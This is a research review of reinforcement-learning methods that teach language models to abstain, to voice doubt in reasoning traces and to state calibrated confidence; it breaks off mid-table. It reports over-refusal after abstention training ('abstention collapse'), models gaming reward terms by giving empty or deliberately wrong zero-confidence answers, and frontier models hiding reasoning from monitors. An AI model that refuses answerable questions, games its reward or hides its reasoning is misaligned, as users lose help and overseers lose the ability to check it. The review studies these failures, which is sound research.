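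| Model | Refusal, UMWP | Refusal, SelfAware | Refusal, SUM | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

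Three of the models now abstained far more often than they had before any RL. Accuracy fell most on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where a drop of 0.07 amounts to about three problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less accuracy on other sets, falling from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K and staying at 0.72 on MATH-500.

Excessive refusal probably doesn't explain all of the loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points on AMC23 although it had hardly learned to refuse.

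That model did learn to refuse when the share of unanswerable problems rose to 30%, reaching a refusal rate of about 0.9. It probably failed to learn at the lower share because it rarely wrote "I don't know", which left RL little to reinforce. Tripling the share of unanswerable problems gave its rare refusals three times as many chances to earn a reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same obstacle on open-ended questions, where RL alone failed because the starting model seldom tried abstaining.

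Higher shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45. The reward gives a reason to expect this. On a mixed training set, "I don't know" has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model is to answer it correctly. If the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart and 10% of problems are unanswerable, it maximizes reward by abstaining on any type of problem it solves less than 11% of the time when answerable. At 50%, it maximizes reward by abstaining on every type it doesn't always solve.

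The experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the claim that their models learned to recognize defective questions and carried this over from mathematics to factual questions. Their conclusion, that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, goes further than this evidence. In training, "I don't know" received no reward when a problem was answerable but the model couldn't solve it. SelfAware doesn't test whether models recognize such problems either, since nobody knows the answers to its questions.

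### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The most cited evidence that reasoning models abstain less is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or outdated information. Another language model judges whether each response abstains, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The benchmark also counts caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions, unlike the test in *The Hallucination Tax*.

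The team compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models they were built from:

| Model | Average accuracy | Share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The 24% in the paper's abstract is the average drop in percentage points. But both reasoning models were distilled and went through no RL of their own, so the drop shows how training on another model's reasoning traces affects abstention. RL could be indirectly responsible if it had removed abstention from the model that generated those traces.

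AbstentionBench does include a cleaner test of RL, which compares Tülu 3 checkpoints from just before and just after the RLVR stage. Abstention fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Differences of one or two points are weak evidence, although Kirichenko and colleagues describe the drop as a surprising degradation. Tülu's RL was also a light final stage that raised accuracy by at most a point, so we can't infer much from it about the long runs that turn a model into a reasoning model.

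*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in newer models. It compared six pairs of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, even though they were told in the prompt that information might be missing. Again, the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, which is only one of the differences between the two versions.

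The same team then trained four reasoning models with GRPO on a set in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. They tried three rewards, and abstention improved with all of them:

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Average trace on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,261 tokens |
| Correct response only | −0.02 | 1,170 tokens |
| Correct response, with a length penalty | −0.09 | 243 tokens |
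| Correct response, with a penalty on text after the trace first notes missing information | −0.03 | 591 tokens |

In the simplest version, the reward depended only on whether the response was correct, and abstaining was the correct response to an unanswerable question. RL on correctness can therefore also make reasoning models more willing to abstain, depending on whether the training set includes questions for which abstaining is correct.

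RL may even teach models to admit ignorance with fewer side effects than imitation does. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on examples refused unanswerable questions most reliably, but it lost accuracy on answerable ones and wrongly refused more of them than any other trained version. The version trained with RL better balanced refusing unanswerable questions with answering the rest.

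### Doubt in the trace, followed by an answer

A model can also write in its trace that a question lacks information and then answer it anyway. An outcome reward encourages this because it does not penalize the doubt.

Kirichenko and colleagues found this pattern in both of their reasoning models. When the judge read the traces as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models often still gave a definite answer. The extra detections don't directly measure how often the models overrode their doubt, because the judge also flagged more traces for questions that did have answers. This problem was worst for s1.1, whose developers optimized it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work at length.

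Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, give figures that limit how common the pattern can be. They gave models 284 unanswerable problems from SUM, with room for 10,000 tokens and an instruction to say "I don't know" if information was missing:

| Model | Abstained | Gave an answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
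| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

The middle column, 17% to 28% of the problems, is the maximum share on which a model could have expressed doubt and then given a definite answer. The more common failure was a trace that ran out of tokens, often returning to the same missing condition after each "wait". Some of those traces would presumably have ended in an answer with a higher token limit, so the maximum applies only to this setting. The second model in the table was already poor at abstaining before Wang's and Kim's teams used it as the starting point for their RL runs.

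To test whether the models had detected the problem, Liu's team interrupted the failed traces and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that never finished, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. The share was smaller among traces that had ended in an answer, but it rose with model size.

This overstates how often the models doubted the question on their own. A long trace can be interrupted in many places, and one stray "I don't know" may be enough to count as doubt. The team therefore also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable. Most of the explanations were correct, but the prompt had already revealed that the question had no answer. Their probes are better evidence because they involve no prompting. By the end of the trace, a probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy in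 most of the models.

Tsvilodub and colleagues had a judge mark the sentences in uninterrupted reasoning traces that mentioned missing information. They found that models needed at most about the first quarter of a trace to identify the gap, so models often notice it early and continue anyway. But all of these studies measured finished models. Showing that RL causes the pattern would require counting overridden doubts before and after a single RL run.

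### Rewards that score abstention separately

Unanswerable training problems teach a model to spot a defective question. Developers have to give "I don't know" a higher reward than a wrong answer on ordinary questions too if they want the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. The usual scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two methods that use this scheme. TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties.

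A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes this as too rigid and varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The threshold stays the same, because abstaining still earns more reward than answering only when the success rate is below 50%. The change strengthens the incentive to abstain on questions that are clearly too hard and to answer those that are clearly easy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, gives 0 for an error and rewards abstention with one minus the estimated chance of success. Its threshold is also 50% before a further correction for refusing too much or too little.

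Small changes in these rewards can have large effects. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. A 2-billion-parameter Granite model never abstained when the reward was −0.5, abstained 7% of the time at −0.25, and abstained on every question at +0.3. At the same +0.3 reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 41% of the questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

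#### When the model stops answering

*KARL* (2026) uses the term "abstention collapse" for what happened to the Granite model and traces it to groups of rollouts that contain only errors and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining always gets a positive advantage. Once every rollout abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, develop this into the most substantial reply to Kalai and colleagues. They accept that the threshold c/(1 + c) is right for a rational test-taker, but prove that RL with the same penalty can push a model towards abstaining on every question. Their result requires that answering every question would lose points on average, and that the model uses shared parameters across questions, so that learning to abstain on hard ones also affects how it responds to easy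 ones.

The model then gets stuck, because the update to its choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.001. It also weakens the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the starting model.

They tested this on short factual questions, tracking 500 that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000, so penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast and began to recover only after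 more than 6,000 steps.

The way GRPO normalizes rewards causes a second problem. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows in proportion to the penalty. A correct answer in its place would get +2.65. Once answers become this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so a model that is supposed to answer only when 90% sure learns to answer when 50% sure.

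The collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues chose training questions on which answering would lose points, and reduced abstention to a choice between two opening tokens with no reasoning trace. TruthRL reported fewer false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues attribute this to its penalty of 1 for wrong answers and probably to training questions on which answering would gain points. But answering hard factual questions can easily lose points. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which at least 33 of more than 36 public frontier models scored below zero with a penalty of 1, because they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

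Their remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, much as in Damani and colleagues' method. The developer then applies the threshold c/(1 + c) to that confidence.

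## Do these words reflect real doubt, and does losing them do harm?

The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues argue that a model recovers from mistakes by expressing its doubt in words, and in several of their experiments, removing those words lowered accuracy. Other teams found that when models recheck their work, they usually change nothing, and that blocking the words can do little harm. Much of the disagreement comes from experiments that removed more than the words, often most of the reasoning trace.

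### Why doubt might have to be written down

In their paper on strategic information allocation, Kim and colleagues consider a model that works alone, without tools or new evidence, so it can make progress only by writing text and continuing from it. They divide this text into procedural information, such as calculations and substitutions, and "epistemic verbalization", which means stating uncertainty about the reasoning itself.

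When a model makes a mistake, each further calculation builds on it, so the trace can stay consistent without getting closer to the answer. The model may detect a problem internally, but on this account that has little effect until the model writes it down, because it generates each token from the text before it. Once the model writes "Is that step correct?", the doubt is part of that text and can lead to a recheck.

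The paper turns this into a bound. Let H be the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain the model still is about it. Assume that whenever H is above some target ε, written doubt lowers it by at least δ with a probability of at least p. The expected number of steps to reach the target is then at most:

(starting H − ε) / (p × δ)

If entropy starts at 3, the target is 0.5, and each step has a one-in-ten chance of lowering entropy by 0.5, the bound is 2.5 / 0.05 = 50 steps. In theory, then, occasional doubt is enough to reach the target entropy.

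The key assumption is that written doubt carries information about the answer, which is the point in dispute. The proof also assumes that uncertainty does not rise at the other steps, so it leaves out false alarms that lead a model away from a correct result. The paper treats low entropy as necessary for success, but low entropy only means that the model has become certain, possibly of a wrong answer.

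Writing down a doubt adds no information in the strict information-theoretic sense, because the model computes its internal assessment from the text so far. It may still help, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and a written doubt saves it from working out the same thing again. Unwritten doubt can also affect later tokens, which can draw on the model's internal states at earlier positions. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much it helps to write the doubt down.

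### Do the words appear when a model is in trouble?

If the words express real doubt, they should be more common on problems that are hard for the model. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models used more of these words on AIME than on easier benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "wait" 75% more often than the one with 14 billion, and "perhaps" 235% more often. Part of the difference is due to the smaller model's longer responses.

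Models also tend to state lower confidence when they use more of these words. Hwang and colleagues asked models to place their confidence in one of ten classes, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared this with how strongly each trace favoured words typical of right answers, such as "therefore", over words typical of wrong ones, such as "wait". The correlation was 0.99 for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and 0.86 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The rank correlations in the same table imply only five or six data points per model, so the team probably averaged the answers within each class first. The correlation across individual answers is likely to be much weaker.

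Token entropy is weaker evidence of real doubt than it seems. In the follow-up paper on self-distillation, Kim and colleagues report an average entropy of 1.34 at the markers, about 3.5 times the overall average. But this measures uncertainty about the next word, not about the answer. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction in their first paper, after finding that token entropy fell similarly in correct and incorrect solutions by two pretrained models.

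In the first paper, the team also measured how closely the internal states of two versions of Qwen3-8B were related to the correct answer on one AIME problem that both began wrongly. In the pretrained version, the relation soon dropped to almost nothing. In the version fine-tuned on reasoning traces, which went on to correct itself, the relation stayed higher and peaked in sentences that evaluated the work so far. It didn't consistently rise at words like "wait". A single problem is only an illustration, but the result supports the team's view that the evaluation matters, not the particular word.

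### Blocking the words during generation

The simplest way to test whether these words matter is to stop the model from producing them. Researchers do this by setting the probability of chosen tokens to zero while the model generates text, without changing its parameters. They call this masking or suppression.

Kim and colleagues masked words including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe" and "check" in two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Performance dropped by 25% in the 32-billion-parameter model and by 19% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Both still did fairly well, and the team suggests that the models found other ways to express the same doubt. Its example includes "Is that correct? Let me check." Both "correct" and "check" are on the paper's list of epistemic tokens, so the mask may also have missed some forms of the words.

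Hwang and colleagues found smaller effects. They suppressed words associated with wrong answers, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but", and separately those associated with right answers, such as "therefore" and "first". The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Nothing blocked | "Wrong-answer" words blocked | "Right-answer" words blocked | Both blocked |
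|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0% | 77.3% | 80.2% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% |

Hwang's team compared two kinds of words, a useful control that Kim's experiment lacks. Blocking any words forces a model into unfamiliar phrasing, which could lower accuracy by itself. Blocking words like "wait" lowered the first two models' accuracy by 3.7 and 4.6 points, against 0.8 and 1.5 for words like "therefore", so the loss seems to depend on which words are blocked. The third model, fine-tuned on only about 1,000 traces, lost no accuracy. Hwang's team suspects that it had copied the style of its training data without learning when the words help.

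The model in the first row is the same one that lost 25% in Kim's experiment. Kim's list was longer and contained more hedges, and Hwang's average includes MATH-500, where the model has less need to recover from mistakes. Either difference could explain much of the gap between the two results.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the confidence training, went further and banned 17 such words. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, this did little harm to RL-trained models. However, QwQ-32B went through extensive RL, and its performance fell more in Hwang's test than the distilled model's did, so it isn't simply that distilled models need the words and RL-trained ones don't.

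Masking also takes these words away suddenly from a model that learned to solve problems with them. When RL removes a word over hundreds of steps, the model can learn other ways of working at the same time. The zero-RL models that reach high accuracy while almost never writing "wait" show that a model can do well without the word if it never relied on it.

Adding the words can also fail to help. Kim's team inserted "Wait" just before the final answer of Qwen3-14B-Base. In the published example, the model wrote that 17 was not the answer, repeated its derivation and concluded that the answer was 17. Including two worked examples full of hesitation in the prompt did raise performance substantially. But those examples also demonstrated long, exploratory working, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from expressing doubt.

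### Training on confident solutions

Fine-tuning can remove doubt more thoroughly than a mask, because the model learns a whole style and not just a list of forbidden words. Kim and colleagues collected two sets of 800 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the starting model in both teams' conflicting RL runs. For one set, the model worked unaided. For the other, it had a correct solution in the prompt and wrote with much less hesitation. They then fine-tuned the original model on each set:

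| Benchmark | Before | After 800 hesitant traces | After 800 confident traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Correct answers in the training data didn't protect the student model. But the comparison between hesitant and confident traces is uneven. The hesitant traces are what the student already writes, so training on them should change little. The confident traces came from a model that had access to the solution, and training on them teaches the student to proceed as if it had access too. They are also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000.

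The first paper contains an earlier version of this experiment with several models. It starts from 800 traces in LIMO, a small curated dataset written by strong reasoning models, in which "wait" appears 77 times per response. For the confident version, a model rewrote the solutions as direct derivations. The scores are for single attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so one problem is worth 3.3 points:

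| Starting model | Before | After hesitant traces | After confident rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 73.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Three models did far better with the hesitant traces, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse with them, and its score fell to zero. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the very low probability the model gave to words like "wait" beforehand, which they say made the style too unfamiliar to learn from 800 examples.

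### Self-distillation

Self-distillation uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes an attempt, while the teacher is also given a correct solution. At every token of the attempt, the algorithm compares the two copies' next-token probabilities and moves the student's towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on each token, while GRPO gives one reward for the whole attempt.

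The method removes expressions of doubt because the teacher is given the solution and so has less uncertainty to express. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 30% after a correct step, while the teacher gives it 2%. Training pushes the student towards 2%. But the student won't have the solution when it works on new problems, so it learns to express the teacher's confidence without the information that justified it.

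Kim and colleagues found that the two copies disagreed more than usual at words that introduce a second look. The average gap between the copies, measured as KL divergence, was 0.076 across common tokens, but it was 0.146 for the most frequent form of "Wait" and reached 0.516 for one form of "Hmm".

When the teacher was given a full solution, including its reasoning, the distilled model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%. The judge model's count of uncertainty expressions fell from 21.4 to 9.2 per response. Giving the teacher only the final write-up reduced the damage. The drop was 12% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, which may mean that weaker models depend more on rechecking their work.

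The damage was also worse when the team kept updating the teacher during training. A more confident student then became the teacher and made the next version of the student even more confident.

When a prompt told the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible, its uncertainty markers rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but a student trained this way still lost much of its accuracy. This fits the claim that the words matter only when they reflect a real difficulty. It may also be that 31 markers were too few, since the unaided model writes 182.

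#### Where less doubt did no harm

On chemistry questions, self-distillation beat GRPO while producing shorter answers with fewer markers of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the task's narrow range. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types as the training questions. The mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, contain problems unlike those in training.

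They tested the idea by repeating their GRPO experiment with self-distillation, again varying the number of training problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses by as much as a factor of eight. On unseen competition problems, performance fell most for the models trained on the fewest problems. A model can apparently stop expressing doubt on tasks it has practised with little harm to its performance on them, but a developer who tests only on similar tasks won't see the harm on unfamiliar ones.

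### Penalizing the words directly

Self-distillation changes much more than the ten marker words, so Kim and colleagues ran a narrower test, using GRPO with a penalty on those words. Wherever the model wrote one, they set that word's advantage to −0.5, or kept the original advantage if it was lower. In a correct rollout with an advantage of +1, this made markers such as "wait" less likely and all other tokens more likely.

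The model ended with shorter responses and lower scores than under ordinary GRPO, although the harm was smaller than under self-distillation. The results appear only as curves, without exact figures. The team calls them causal evidence that suppressing uncertainty contributes to the decline.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the words, but the penalty applied to "check", "likely" and "actually" even where they expressed no doubt, and it shortened the whole response. A control run with the same penalty on ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the harm comes from disrupting the model's normal phrasing.

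### How much could shorter traces explain?

On hard problems, cutting a trace from 12,000 tokens to 2,000 removes calculations, special cases and alternative methods as well as hesitation. If length were the whole explanation, the harm should be greatest on the problems that need the most working. The results fit that pattern, since the model lost 63% of its score on AIME 2024 with the confident traces but only 29% on MATH-500. However, losing expressions of doubt would produce the same pattern, because a model has more mistakes to recover from on harder problems.

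Shortening responses isn't always harmful. In Kou's seeding experiment, responses shrank by more than two-thirds while accuracy nearly doubled. But many of that model's responses were unfinished at the start, so there was plenty of useless text to remove.

One pair of example traces in the self-distillation paper shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. The problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The answer is 45. The self-distilled model worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, then multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 to get 1,000. It left out the requirement that the digits in the top row add up to 8.

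The GRPO model used that condition and got 45, the right answer. In the published excerpt, it found the condition through ordinary algebra and wrote "Wait, let me check if there are constraints I missed" only after reaching that answer. Working through the problem more fully helped the model in this case, and the check it made after expressing doubt only confirmed the result.

To separate the effect of the uncertainty markers from the effect of length, researchers would need traces that differ in only one of the two. They could delete the markers from the 12,000-token traces, keep every calculation and correction, and fine-tune on the result. They could also collect short traces that the model wrote unaided, with their hesitation intact. If the edited long traces did no harm, the words themselves would matter little. If the short hesitant traces did as much harm as the confident ones, length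 would be the better explanation.

### Second looks that change nothing

The case against these words starts with Kang and colleagues' finding that most rechecks leave the answer unchanged and very few correct a mistake. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, likewise found only weak links between markers such as "wait" and improvement.

Rechecking can be useful even if each recheck rarely fixes an error. If each recheck had a 2% chance of fixing one, about one in ten traces with five rechecks would include a fix. Kang's figures also begin at the first candidate answer, so they leave out doubts that changed the model's approach before that point.

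Hwang and colleagues studied those earlier doubts by comparing DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model with s1.1, which had learned from far fewer traces. Before the point where the right answer suddenly became likely, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the DeepSeek model. But a "wait" in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a jump of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. How often a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor guide to how useful the word is. The team notes that these are correlations and that only changing individual "waits" could show what they cause.

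Kim and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the weak correlations. They treat doubt and correction as separate, because a model can express doubt, check again and rightly change nothing. On this view, we should expect only weak links between "wait" and correction. But this explanation makes their theory harder to refute, because neither a correction nor its absence counts against it. A better test is whether the doubt appears where something is wrong.

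### Planted errors

Kou and colleagues ran such a test using two copies of a partial solution to each problem, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error added. The model continued both copies, and a program recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of copies with an error where a marker appeared, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct copies where one appeared.

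Both rates can rise simply because a model writes "wait" more often. Signal detection theory, a set of methods from psychology, therefore separates sensitivity, written d′, from the criterion, written c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means that the marker distinguishes errors from correct steps more reliably. A lower c means that the model writes it more readily in both situations. These are the results for OLMo-3 7B before and after its RL-Zero run, with the two approximate hit rates worked out from the other figures:

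| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" before RL | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" after RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| Any marker before RL | about 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any marker after RL | about 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |

For "wait" after RL, the z-scores of the hit rate and false-alarm rate are 0.63 and −0.66, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.29. The model became more sensitive to errors and more likely to write the word. Kou's team had wrongly predicted that false alarms would rise without any gain in sensitivity, because overuse would make the word meaningless.

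A single "wait" is still a weak signal of an error. If one step in ten contains an error, then at these rates 21% of "waits" would follow an error before RL and 24% after it, so about three-quarters would still be false alarms. The larger change is in steps not followed by a "wait", where the chance of an error falls from 6.8% before RL to 3.8% after it.

False alarms rose by only about a quarter, while the word became 2.5 times as frequent in the model's ordinary responses. Part of that increase is probably repetition, as in "Wait, wait", which this test counts only once.

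The gain in sensitivity didn't appear in every RL run. When RL followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the figures for all markers together changed much less:

| Model | d′ before and after RL | c before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

The planted errors were all arithmetic slips, which are easier to notice than a bad choice of method. The hit rates could be lower for a model's own mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models corrected errors in solutions given to them but often missed the same errors in their own work.

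#### Does writing "wait" cause a revision?

The planted-error test shows what makes a model write "wait", but it doesn't measure how the word affects the reasoning that follows. Kou and colleagues tried to measure that effect by inserting either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step. As scored by their judge model, the RL-trained OLMo-3 revised the step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". Before RL, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%.

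If those labels were right, the word would influence the model, and RL would have strengthened that influence. But the labels come from the same judge that missed most of the revisions human annotators marked. An automatic check for changed values found no difference between the two words, though only 5 of the 50 changes it flagged were real. The team rightly calls the experiment inconclusive.

A related attempt to use the signal also failed. The team blocked "wait" after steps where the model's token entropy was low, presumably because doubt seemed less necessary there. In tests on four models, the method didn't meet the criteria they had set in advance.

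### What a reader can infer from the words

Losing these words could make a model harder to monitor even if its accuracy stayed the same, because a written doubt can point to a step worth checking. Kou's results show that one RL run can change both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so anyone monitoring a model has to measure both for each version. Counts of "wait" can't be compared across versions as a fixed measure of doubt.

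The experiments above also depend on open models that write out most of their working. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can control more of what their reasoning shows when asked. If such a model's trace has no "wait" or "maybe", the model may have had no doubts, or it may have dealt with them without writing them down. The institute says that other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

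## What does calibration training reward, and does it make stated confidence reliable?

Calibration training rewards a model for estimating its own chance of being right, usually as a number that it writes after the answer. On questions like those in training, this can make the number much more reliable with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the number usually improves but can still be far off, and in one set of runs it didn't change at all. The main methods reward numbers or probabilities, not words such as "maybe" or "wait" in the reasoning trace.

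### A reward for honest numbers

The method that most later work builds on is RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), from Damani and colleagues. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence gets −0.01.

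Suppose the answer has a true chance p of being right. The expected reward is then:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The best report is therefore the true chance, and it earns p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.27 |
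| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting honest confidence gives the best expected score, as it does here. The reward also favours answers that are more likely to be correct, because the expected reward under honest reporting is p², where p is the chance that the answer is correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

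The Brier term alone would not have this second property. A model whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct would receive an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for the 60% answer and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further with only the Brier term. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero.

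#### Why the penalty must be bounded

The logarithmic score is another proper rule. It charges −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest model earns the following (with natural logarithms):

| True chance of being right | Reward with Brier term | Reward with logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
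| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic term, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right gets a higher average reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

To rule this out, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong, at every confidence level q. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so the bonus of 1 in RLCR is just sufficient. A bonus of 0.5 would be too small, because an answer with a 25% chance of being correct would earn −0.06 on average. For the logarithmic score the difference is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

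Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem in a guessing game. The model was given up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or answer −1 with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and reached 34.4% accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

The failure didn't appear on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than the Brier version. Giving a deliberately wrong answer increases the reward only when the model is unsure, and the model has to do it often enough for RL to reinforce it. The bound therefore guards against a failure that may not happen in a given run.

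### What RLCR changed

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues altered the HotpotQA training questions so that uncertainty was often justified. Each question normally comes with two paragraphs containing the facts needed to answer it. The team removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions and tested it on ordinary HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

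The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, ECE |
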